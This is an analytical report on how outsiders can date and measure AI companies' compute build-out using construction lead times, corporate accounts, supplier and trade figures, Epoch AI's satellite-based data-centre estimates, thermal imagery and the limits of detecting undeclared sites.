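Musk had described the same problem at Tesla in June 2024, after CNBC obtained Nvidia emails showing that he had redirected 12,000 H100s from Tesla to his social media company, X. He said Tesla had no place to switch them on, so they would have sat in a warehouse.

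An analyst who assumes that chips start working three months after they are sold will therefore sometimes count them long before they are in use. When a building later gets power, its owner's working compute may jump even though the owner has bought no chips recently. The jump would reflect a purchasing decision made a year or more earlier.

AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a company has little reason to buy them just to store them. A large stock of idle chips suggests that the company hoped to add compute faster than its builders could make room for it, or that it ordered early because it feared a shortage.

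### When building slows for other reasons

Construction can also stop while developers still want to build. On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered an audit of data centres that were applying for grid connections. The same day, ERCOT suspended its first group study of large power users and stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 MW or more. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits. He was worried about the grid and facing an election, as residents across the state objected to pollution, water use and rising bills.

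The regulator resumed permits on 16 November, and the first appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, Kern reports. The grid pause lasted longer, and National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott on 3 November, had promised in her campaign to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

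Texas has 14 of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue, more than any other state. An analyst who saw the number of new American permits or connections fall in October 2026 might have concluded that AI companies were losing confidence. Comparing states would have helped test that explanation, because a developer's decision to slow down should also have affected its projects in Ohio and Virginia, whereas an order from the Texas governor should have affected only those in Texas.

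Other obstacles are more widespread, so this comparison will not always work. CNews reports that the data firm SynMax estimated about 40 per cent of the American data centres due to open in 2026 could be late, and that industry executives blamed problems with electricity and electrical equipment. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, adds local opposition and shortages of skilled workers. According to a columnist in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, American voters approved limits on data centres in 44 of the 45 local ballots from November that had been counted at the time of writing. A delay is therefore weak evidence that a site's owner has changed its mind. Later satellite images may show how long work stopped, but the reason usually has to come from another source.

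### Working back from the first day of power

An analyst who knows when a site first drew power can estimate when someone decided to build it. Suppose a site first drew power on 1 December 2026. The estimates below use the lead times given earlier, with the same allowance of three to 12 months for finding a site and getting permits before construction. For a transformer ordered after the decision, they add three months for installation to the average waits of 128 to 143 weeks that American buyers faced in 2024 and 2025. Using the longer waits of late 2026 would date the decision too early.

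| Kind of site | Time from decision to power | Probable date of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Converted building, on-site generators, chips already available | 4–6 months | June to August 2026 |
| Converted building, on-site generators, chips made to order | 9–12 months | December 2025 to March 2026 |
| New building in Ulanqab | 15–30 months | June 2024 to September 2025 |
| New building in the United States, power equipment already reserved | 21–36 months | December 2023 to March 2025 |
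| New building in the United States, transformer ordered after the decision | 32–36 months | December 2023 to April 2024 |

Without knowing the kind of site, the analyst could say only that the decision came between December 2023 and August 2026. An old photograph showing an empty field would rule out the conversions and move the latest possible date back to September 2025. If the site was also in the United States, the range would narrow to about 15 months, ending in March 2025. The decision could not then have been a response to anything that happened in 2026.

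These ranges are for projects that went smoothly. If a permit dispute stopped construction for six months, the decision was probably made about six months earlier than the table shows. Plans for a site that needed new grid infrastructure might date from 2021 or earlier, in which case the utility may have planned the upgrade for other customers before the AI developer arrived.

The table also dates the decision to build the site, which the AI company may not have made. McEntush notes that many developers in Texas propose data centres before they have a customer. If an AI company leased one of these when it was nearly finished, the developer may have committed to the project two or three years before the power came on, and the AI company only a few months before.

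## What company accounts, orders and trade figures show

A company's accounts can show who committed the money and in which quarter, which is often unclear from its buildings. However, accounts are published after a delay, and each kind of record captures a different moment in the purchase.

| Record | What it measures | When it appears | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | Equipment and buildings acquired during the quarter | About four weeks after the quarter ends | Most rented compute, and what the equipment is for |
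| Spending guidance | Planned capital expenditure, usually for one year | With the quarterly results | Plans for later years |
| Purchase commitments | Goods and services ordered but not yet delivered | With the quarterly accounts | How much of the total is for chips |
| Leases not yet begun | Buildings and power that a company has promised to rent | With the quarterly accounts | How far construction has got |
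| Nvidia's sales | Hardware delivered to customers | Three to four weeks after the quarter ends | Most buyers' names, and chips that Google or Amazon design themselves |
| Taiwanese monthly sales | Revenue of TSMC and the firms that assemble servers | By about the 10th of the next month | Customers and, usually, products |
| Customs data | Goods that cross a border | One to five weeks after the month ends, depending on the country | Domestic deliveries and the final user |

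Purchase commitments can reveal an order months before capital expenditure does, as the order for 100,000 extra chips placed in November 2026 illustrates. Suppose the buyer is a listed company whose financial year follows the calendar, and the factories have spare capacity. The company would include the order in its purchase commitments as of the end of December, which it would publish around the start of February 2027. The chips would arrive in May, raising the capital expenditure reported in late July, and would start running in August. Purchase commitments would therefore give about six months' warning, compared with a few weeks at most from capital expenditure.

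### Dating the rise in spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. By July 2026 they expected to spend more than $725 billion that year, according to Financial Express' *Google earnings fine print*. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, recorded their guidance for 2026 at three dates:

| Company | January | July | October |
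|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

Nearly three quarters of the increase from 2025 was already in the January figures. But companies usually give investors a budget for the year in January, so the timing reflects the reporting calendar more than any decision. A company that changed its plans in August 2025 could have published the same number in January as one that changed them in December.

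A company's results can hint at its spending plans before it publishes a budget. In October 2026 Amazon told investors to expect "meaningfully more" spending in 2027, and Alphabet promised a significant increase, though neither gave a figure. An analyst who waits for the 2027 budgets will date those plans at least three months too late.

Between January and July the total rose by almost $90 billion, using the midpoint of each range. Microsoft accounted for about $35 billion of that, but Fitzgerald had only an estimate for Microsoft in January, so part of the rise may come from correcting that estimate. The remaining $50 billion or so is stronger evidence of new plans, because the other three companies revised their own figures. Alphabet did so in April and July, so each of its revisions can be dated to within about three months.

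A higher budget may also buy the same hardware at a higher price. Nvidia has passed some of its suppliers' price increases on to buyers of its newest servers, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Says AI Demand Still Outstrips Supply Despite Export Controls*. If all prices rose by 10 per cent, a company that spent 10 per cent more would get no extra compute.

Quarterly spending can change sharply without a change of plan. Amazon's rose 44 per cent between the second and third quarters, while its forecast for the year stayed at about $220 billion. It had spent $175.7 billion by the end of September, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. If the forecast is right, Amazon will spend only about $44 billion in the fourth quarter, far less than in the third. Alphabet, by contrast, would have to increase its spending from $51 billion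 in the third quarter to $63–73 billion in the fourth just to carry out the plan it published in July.

Falls in these figures also need careful interpretation. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers of computing capacity were late, so the cut does not show that it wanted less capacity.

Analysts who switch between sources can also mistake a difference in what is counted for a change in spending. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' third-quarter spending at just over $210 billion, while the Financial Times, as summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, reports $207 billion. Nearly all the difference is in Amazon's figure, to which Fitzgerald adds finance leases, long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases.

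Company accounts date the publication of a new plan to within about three months. They show only that the company made the decision before publication, and for plans announced in January it could have decided much earlier.

### Promises to buy and rent

The sharpest change in the record is in Alphabet's purchase commitments, which reached $811 billion at the end of June 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*). That was nearly $500 billion more than three months earlier, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story (*谷歌未来支出承诺飙升至8110亿美元*). By the end of September the total was $924.4 billion (company quarterly filing, cited in Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

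Alphabet raised its spending guidance for 2026 by only $15 billion between April and July, so most of the new commitments must be for later years or for things outside the capital budget. It classed about $201 billion of the June total as short-term. The commitments include electricity, inventory and content licences as well as chips and data centres, and Alphabet has been stockpiling its TPUs to sell to other companies, so outsiders cannot work out from the total how many chips are for Google's own use. Small changes are also hard to detect, because an extra $5 billion order would have raised the September figure by only about half of 1 per cent.

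A company's capital expenditure can leave out large projects that it leases. Alphabet has promised to pay $130.5 billion for data-centre and energy leases that have not started. Meta owns 20 per cent of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost a combined $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Its partners are therefore paying for about $33 billion of the construction.

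A supplier's accounts sometimes reveal the plans of a customer that publishes no accounts. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee OpenAI's rent under 20-year leases on nine buildings in Ohio with about 4.25 GW of capacity. Nvidia disclosed that the first guarantee should take effect in its 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). SoftBank backs the developer, SB Energy, so this is probably the campus for which SoftBank ordered almost 8 GW of equipment from GE Vernova. Together, the two suppliers' accounts give the site's size, tenant and approximate opening date more than a year ahead.

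Nvidia could eventually owe up to $118 billion on all its guarantees, including up to $105 billion on the Ohio buildings. It has paid nothing so far, and each Ohio guarantee starts only when the building is ready for use. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge* reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, warned that some guarantees would lapse if projects ran late or failed to find other funding. The Ohio guarantees are good evidence that OpenAI wants the site but weaker evidence that it will open on time.

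### Suppliers' sales and customs data

Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to 25 October, 110 per cent more than a year earlier, according to results it published on 17 November. MarketBeat reports that demand was still well above supply in December, so if a customer doubled its order in September, Nvidia's total sales might not have changed.

Nvidia's orders from its suppliers are a better guide to future sales. Its supply commitments grew from $119 billion to $279 billion and then $390 billion in two quarters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. About $203 billion of that falls due in the financial year that roughly matches calendar 2027, so Nvidia expects to sell much more hardware that year. But it attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts, and fear of the memory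 shortage alone could explain those.

Sales may also rise suddenly because Nvidia is selling chips it already had in stock. Its inventory of finished chips would then fall, but its accounts would not show who bought them.

Listed companies in Taiwan must report each month's sales by about the 10th of the following month, so TSMC's revenue is public long before its quarterly accounts. The same rule applies to Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, which assemble many of the world's AI servers. Depending on the company, their figures also include phones, laptops or ordinary servers, and a large shipment that leaves a day late can move a lot of revenue into the next month. Several months of strong sales at all the assemblers would be good evidence that more servers are being delivered worldwide, but the figures would rarely reveal a single buyer's decision.

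Customs agencies record where goods go, which sales figures usually leave out. Taiwan publishes its main export figures about a week after the month ends, and the United States publishes its import figures about five weeks after. A rise in Taiwanese server exports to a country with few data centres could point to a new project. But customs codes generally group AI servers with other computers, and chips that are made and installed in the same country never appear in trade figures.

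The destination recorded in trade figures can also be misleading. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese companies can use American chips installed in Southeast Asia, and that the US Commerce Department began restricting shipments there in November. Malaysian import figures would include such chips without showing who wanted them. Under the new rules, customers must certify that they know who is allowed inside their data centres before Nvidia can ship to them. Those certificates should be far more informative than trade statistics for the officials and suppliers who can read them.

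### Counting chips by owner

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns the world's AI chips by combining company disclosures, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own estimates of total sales. In one count based on these data, 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips had an identified owner. The other 4.5 million, or 22 per cent, belonged to owners that Epoch AI had not identified individually.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) identifies owners of AI chips including the largest American cloud companies and xAI, and counts Chinese customers as a group. Smaller cloud companies, universities, manufacturers or governments could own the remaining chips, but Epoch AI has no definitive breakdown. A secret project with 100,000 chips would make up about 2 per cent of this remainder, so the count cannot rule one out.

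Epoch AI's chip count can make a very large secret programme less likely. Fewer than 5 million of the chips it counted have no identified owner. If a secret programme owned 5 million of the counted chips, some attributions would have to be wrong, or the programme would have to be using chips that belong on paper to a named company. Even a small attribution error could matter, because 5 per cent of the chips attributed to named companies is nearly 800,000. The programme could also own chips that the sales estimates missed.

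The computing power of the unidentified chips is even less certain. They would amount to 4.5 million H100-equivalents if all were H100s, but more than 10 million if all were Google's seventh-generation TPUs, which have about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100.

Nvidia's latest sales suggest that the owners of AI hardware may be getting harder to trace. Its largest cloud customers bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products in the October quarter, and other customers bought $47.5 billion. Growth rates reported by Tom's Hardware imply that these other customers' share rose from about 31 per cent to 44 per cent in a year. Epoch AI identifies some of them, so the unidentified share may have grown less. Google is easier to follow because it holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Roughly three quarters of Google's compute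 comes from its own TPUs, which Nvidia's sales figures don't include.

Ownership does not show who uses the chips, because most leading developers rent them. In September Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of the compute that five developers use for research, training and serving customers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). If a developer decides to accelerate by renting more chips, the increase should appear in these estimates sooner than in any list of owners, provided Epoch AI can find evidence of the contract.

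### Customers who want more compute

Cloud companies say they are spending more because customers are asking for more than they can supply. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that strong demand for AI infrastructure and services had helped Google Cloud's revenue grow 82 per cent in a year. Alphabet's capital expenditure roughly doubled over the same period. On those figures, customer demand could explain most of the increase in spending.

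The case is weaker for Amazon, where cloud revenue grew 39 per cent in the year to the third quarter while capital expenditure grew 102 per cent. But Amazon has to build data centres before it can sell their capacity, and it believes that its cloud business can grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. The faster growth in spending is consistent with that belief as well as with a decision to develop better models.

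Signed contracts are better evidence of demand than executives' forecasts. Rijo reports that Alphabet's revenue backlog, the work customers have ordered but Alphabet has not yet delivered, was $567.7 billion at the end of September. That is well below its $924.4 billion of purchase commitments. The two totals cover different periods and products, but they suggest that Alphabet has ordered a great deal for its own services or for customers it has yet to sign. Some of the backlog comes from companies Alphabet has invested in, including $16.8 billion from a joint venture called Crux AI.

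Meta is a useful comparison because it built its data centres mainly for its own products, so cloud customers cannot account for most of its spending. Demand from its own users might explain it, since Meta says its Muse models need a lot of compute to run. Meta also expects to make these models more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. If it does and its spending keeps rising, demand from present users will become a less convincing explanation, although cheaper models could attract many more users.

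Equipment that one company buys to meet customer demand can also accelerate AI development at another. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had committed to buying at least 5 GW of computing capacity as part of a deal in which Alphabet invests in Anthropic. If the 5 GW refers to IT power, and the site resembles either New Carlisle or Colossus 2, it would run roughly 4 to 6 million H100-equivalents. Alphabet can truthfully say that the equipment meets a customer's demand. Whether anyone decided to accelerate depends on whether Anthropic uses it to serve more customers or to train a more capable model sooner than planned.

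Finance.ua reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45 billion more than their businesses generated in the third quarter. Neither Alphabet nor Meta bought back any shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025. Spending on that scale is hard to dismiss as publicity, but it doesn't show whether the companies decided to accelerate AI development.

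### Why a developer that expects fast progress may buy cautiously

Small orders, like large ones, can be misleading evidence of a company's intentions. In early 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why he did not buy more compute if he expected artificial general intelligence soon. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei's reason was financial, because he has to commit to data centres one or two years before he can know how much customers will pay for the models.

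The Decoder reported that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold each year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. At that rate, it would approach $1 trillion in 2027. Amodei said he could order $1 trillion of compute to start at the end of that year, but if revenue reached only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. He also thought revenue could take years to follow a technical breakthrough, so the company could go bankrupt even if he was right about when the technology would arrive.

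Suppose a developer must order either $80 billion or $40 billion of compute now for a later year. Every $4 of compute can support up to $5 of revenue, there are no other costs, and the developer cannot cancel or resell what it does not need. Customers will turn out to want either $100 billion or $50 billion of its services.

| Order | Customers want $100bn | Customers want $50bn |
|---|---|---|
| $80bn of compute | $20bn profit | $30bn loss |
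| $40bn of compute | $10bn profit | $10bn profit |

If the developer is 80 per cent confident of the higher demand, both orders give the same average profit:

0.8 × $20bn − 0.2 × $30bn = $10bn

At 90 per cent confidence, the larger order would earn the developer $15 billion on average, $5 billion more than the smaller one. But if the developer has only $20 billion in reserve, the larger order also carries a one-in-ten chance of bankruptcy, which would wipe out the company's future value. The smaller order is better if that value is more than $50 billion, since a tenth of $50 billion is the extra $5 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so a developer like it could be 90 per cent sure of rapid growth and still order half the compute it expected to need.

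The risk is smaller if the developer can pass some of it to others. It might resell spare capacity during a shortage, but probably not if demand had fallen across the industry. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio puts part of the risk on Nvidia, which may let OpenAI take on a site that the landlord would not otherwise have built for it. Alphabet could survive the $30 billion loss in the example, because its operating profit was $40.8 billion in the second quarter. A small order from Alphabet would therefore be better evidence that it expects slow progress than the same order from Anthropic.

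In May 2026 Amodei said that growth had far exceeded the capacity Anthropic had planned for. The company had planned cautiously, which protected it from bankruptcy but left it short of compute. A developer in that position might place a huge order just to catch up with customer demand, and outsiders could mistake the order for a decision to develop more capable AI sooner.

### Spending outside the published accounts

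Private companies do not have to publish quarterly accounts, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, went public only in June 2026. According to Finance.ua, it plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027 to expand the Colossus data centres. The increase of about $190 billion is more than Microsoft expects to spend in 2026. The totals for the four big cloud companies exclude SpaceX, so an analyst comparing those totals for 2026 and 2027 could miss one of the largest changes of plan in the industry.

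Appropriations can reveal an open government programme earlier than company accounts, but their categories are often broad. An agency may pay for AI compute from a general research budget or as part of a cloud contract. Under a cloud contract, the chips appear in the cloud company's capital expenditure and the agency's payments look like an ordinary purchase of services. The United States publishes its total intelligence budget but not the classified programmes within it, so a large AI project could replace another programme without changing the public figure.

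If a government hides its spending by buying Nvidia chips through a contractor, Nvidia's sales will still include them, even if outsiders can't identify the real customer. Nvidia may not know who it is either, especially if the contractor also has ordinary commercial business. An investigator would then have to compare the number of chips delivered to the contractor with the number its data centres could hold.

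## What satellites, permits and power records show

To estimate how many chips a contractor's data centres could hold, an investigator has to find the buildings, estimate their power and convert that power into chips. Epoch AI publishes its method for doing this, and other analysts can repeat much of it if they can afford recent, sharp satellite images. These cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

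### Finding the site

Most searches begin with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post that names a town or county. The analyst then looks through free images of the area for cleared land and large buildings, and buys sharper images of likely sites. Epoch AI, for example, learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. It searched Madison County and found a large patch of bare earth and buildings that closely resembled an Amazon data centre it had studied in Indiana. It came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in New Albany, Ohio, while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project.

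The Federation of American Scientists doubted that analysts could identify even a very large data centre from satellite images alone without knowing roughly where to look, because the buildings can resemble other industrial sites. The best-documented sites therefore tend to be those that journalists or local officials have already written about.

Permits are less useful abroad because many countries do not publish them, but Epoch AI can still use satellite images there. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* applies this method to a Chinese site with an estimated 221 MW of IT power. In a recent image, the ninth building had all its cooling units in place and only its roof was unfinished. Based on how long earlier buildings took, Epoch AI expected the building to open by the end of 2026.

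### From fans to megawatts

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building limits how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. Epoch AI then calculates:

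IT power = heat removed per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead factor is slightly above 1 because lights and power supplies also give off heat. To get the whole facility's power, Epoch AI usually multiplies the IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others.

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how this works. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these measurements the model predicts that the towers can remove 210.5 MW of heat. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute can carry away 4.396 kW:

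144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW = 211,700 kW, or about 212 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 per cent, but they measure how much heat the towers can remove, which may be far more than the computers produce. With an overhead of 1.2 or less, they would imply at least 175 MW of IT power, while Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each building. Epoch AI also used regulatory filings for this site and may have treated some towers as spare capacity. An analyst with only the photograph and the general formula would probably have overestimated the building's power by a factor of two or more.

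### From megawatts to chips

The number of chips a building could hold is roughly its IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the server and network. An H100 needs about 1.45 kW in total, so a building with 79 MW of IT power could hold about 54,000.

Google mostly uses its own TPUs, though, and no photograph shows which kind is under the roof. Epoch AI infers the kind from the date the building opened and the chips Google had recently acquired. It gets these results for Omaha:

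| Building | Opening date | IT power | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

All five buildings have the same power, but the last should have ten times as much compute as the first. Guessing the chip generation wrong could therefore cause a much larger error in the compute estimate than miscounting a fan.

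The dates are partly guesses too. The third building looked almost complete in an image from mid-May 2026, so Epoch AI assumed that it opened at the end of June. The fourth and fifth buildings were still empty plots in that image. Epoch AI expects them because Google has cleared enough land for two more buildings, and estimates their dates from how long the third one took. These two buildings account for more than three quarters of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projects Omaha will reach in 2028.

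### How large the errors are

Epoch AI estimates that 80 per cent of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The three open buildings at Omaha have an estimated 237 MW between them, so the true figure is probably between about 170 and 330 MW.

When Epoch AI compared its cooling model with other evidence, the predictions fell between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference values. This may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted it using some of the same data. The product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

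Misidentifying the equipment can lead to much larger errors. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It noticed only because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, and it might have missed an error that produced a more plausible number. The model also does not apply to Amazon's standard buildings, because they can house tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside.

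Analysts can reduce these errors by combining sources. Epoch AI has six estimates of the power of each building at Abilene, based on sources such as direct reports, cooling equipment and chip numbers. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, including cooling and other overheads, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. At xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, the cooling equipment alone gave a range of 200 to 500 MW. The local utility's records were much more precise, giving the location and capacity of two substations, one of them a planned 150 MW unit. The Federation of American Scientists inferred from satellite images that a third substation of similar size would also supply about 150 MW. This matches the utility's announcement in May 2025 that xAI wanted another 150 MW. The person who wrote the federation's analysis also worked on Epoch AI's catalogue, so the two groups' estimates for Memphis are not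 independent.

With errors of this size, an analyst can easily tell a 200 MW site from a 1 GW site, but would probably not notice if a developer put 20 per cent more chips into a building than it had planned.

### How much of the world's compute is in the catalogue

Epoch AI's catalogue covered 13 American sites when it launched in November 2025. They held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, a share that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives as about 15 per cent. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* correctly reported this as the share that Epoch AI had found. The other 85 per cent was mostly in data centres that Epoch AI had not yet studied, and was not hidden.

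By December 2026 Epoch AI's data-centre catalogue had grown to cover 96 sites and an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute. The sites have a combined 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and usually leaves out those that opened before 2024. It believes that data centres below 100 MW could together hold significant compute.

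Much of the growth in Epoch AI's total since 2025 comes from searching more widely, so comparing the same sites at both dates is a better way to measure the pace of construction than comparing the two totals. Forecasts from satellite images can also be too optimistic, even though they rely less on companies' promises. Some of the sites have grown more slowly than Epoch AI predicted. In November 2025 it expected Microsoft's site near Atlanta to reach about 1 GW of total power in March 2026. Late in the year it estimated the site's IT power at 636 MW, which would be less than 1 GW in total even with unusually high overheads. Epoch AI also expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, but the latest estimate is 1.11 million.

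### Comparing announcements with photographs

Satellite images are especially useful for checking claims about progress. Khazna, an Emirati data-centre company, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had started building a 100 MW site in Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists found a free image from the previous day that showed disturbed ground, so the announcement was accurate. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was still incomplete in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had originally promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026.

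Fermi America, which raised $746 million from investors in October 2025, planned to open its first million square feet in Texas by April 2026 and generate 1 GW by the end of the year. Its website described the initial phase of construction as complete, but Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) found that Fermi had not started its first building by April. The site was still cleared land, so a government that counted Fermi's announcement as new American capacity would have been preparing for a data centre that did not yet exist.

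SynMax made the same comparison across the country and estimated that about 40 per cent of the American projects due in 2026 could be late. The Financial Times published the estimate on 16 April, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. SynMax expected some projects for Microsoft and OpenAI to miss their deadlines by more than three months.

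One of the projects was a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that images from early April showed six cleared plots, with signs of construction on only one. SynMax thought one building might open by the end of the year but considered 2027 more likely. OpenAI and Oracle replied that their projects were on schedule. They may have been measuring progress against private schedules rather than the public dates, but ten buildings were clearly not going to be ready in 2026.

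Two other groups reached similar conclusions. Sightline Climate, a data firm, estimated in February that up to half of the data centres due worldwide in 2026 could face delays, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Up to 11 GW of that capacity showed no sign of construction. A white paper from the Oxford Smith School and the financial firm Marex found that up to half of planned AI data centres were behind schedule.

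Total construction fell short of the plan by less than these delays suggest. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* reviews a list the company saved in September 2025 of 168 projects, totalling 11 GW of capacity, that were due by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW of that capacity opened on time, but about 10 GW opened across the market in that period, roughly half of it from projects that SynMax added to its database later. SynMax sells these forecasts and did the check itself, but its count of the projects it missed is probably the most trustworthy part because it is unflattering to the company.

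Counting only late buildings can also give a misleading picture of a single campus. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* describes a campus where the company expected one building to open six months late and another more than seven months early.

### Checking whether a site is running

A finished data centre may wait months for chips or power, and an ordinary photograph will not show when it starts work. Thermal cameras can help, because working chips heat the cooling equipment. The satellite company SatVu takes thermal images at 3.5-metre resolution, sharp enough to pick out separate cooling plants and substations. Its article *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that heat often reveals a new site days or weeks before the owner announces it. However, the article is advertising and does not test how often the method gets the date right.

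Drone flights over a data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, indicate that its first 50 MW hall probably started work four to eight months later than an industry database indicated. The database listed the hall as operating from October 2025, but SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) found that its rooftop cooling equipment was uniformly cold on 9 March 2026. The second hall, also listed as operational, was still a steel frame with some of its walls. By 25 June, 25 of the site's 62 generators were running, according to SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report (Clone)*. Parts of the first hall's cooling equipment were warm and others were still cool, so SynMax concluded that the hall was running at partial load.

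The newsroom Floodlight also flew a thermal drone over Southaven, Mississippi, and found xAI running gas turbines that had no state permit, according to *Images confirm xAI is continuing to defy EPA regulations in Mississippi*. An ordinary photograph could have shown the turbines but not that they were burning gas. State regulators maintained that turbines on trailers did not need a permit.

Neither kind of image shows who is using the chips. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but labels this "speculative", even though Google owns the site, the chips and DeepMind. The users of rented data centres are even harder to identify, because several customers can share a building.

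Satellite images also don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, because the roof looks equally warm in both cases. A change in temperature is ambiguous too, because the load varies with maintenance and idle time, and data centres typically average only 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity. A thermal image is evidence that a data centre is active, but an investigator needs documents or people to learn what the chips are used for.

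### How small a site outsiders can find

Most of the owners discussed so far have been building openly, and some have been advertising. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, looked at how well outsiders could find data centres that no one had declared. They reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that six relied on satellites to find undeclared sites, but that the proposals did not assess how small a site could become before detection failed. Their own estimates for owners who make no effort to hide are:

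| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for a building of this size | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign |

A 10,000-chip data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious, although it could belong to a factory or a cryptocurrency mine.

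The evidence for the 10,000-chip limit is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten relied on a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, who had built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish that small data centres are undetectable. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four out of four about 6 per cent of the time:

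0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

The perfect score on large sites also rests on only ten sites. A program that normally misses one large site in ten would find all ten 35 per cent of the time. With 30 sites, it would find them all about 4 per cent of the time. None of the four misses was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range.

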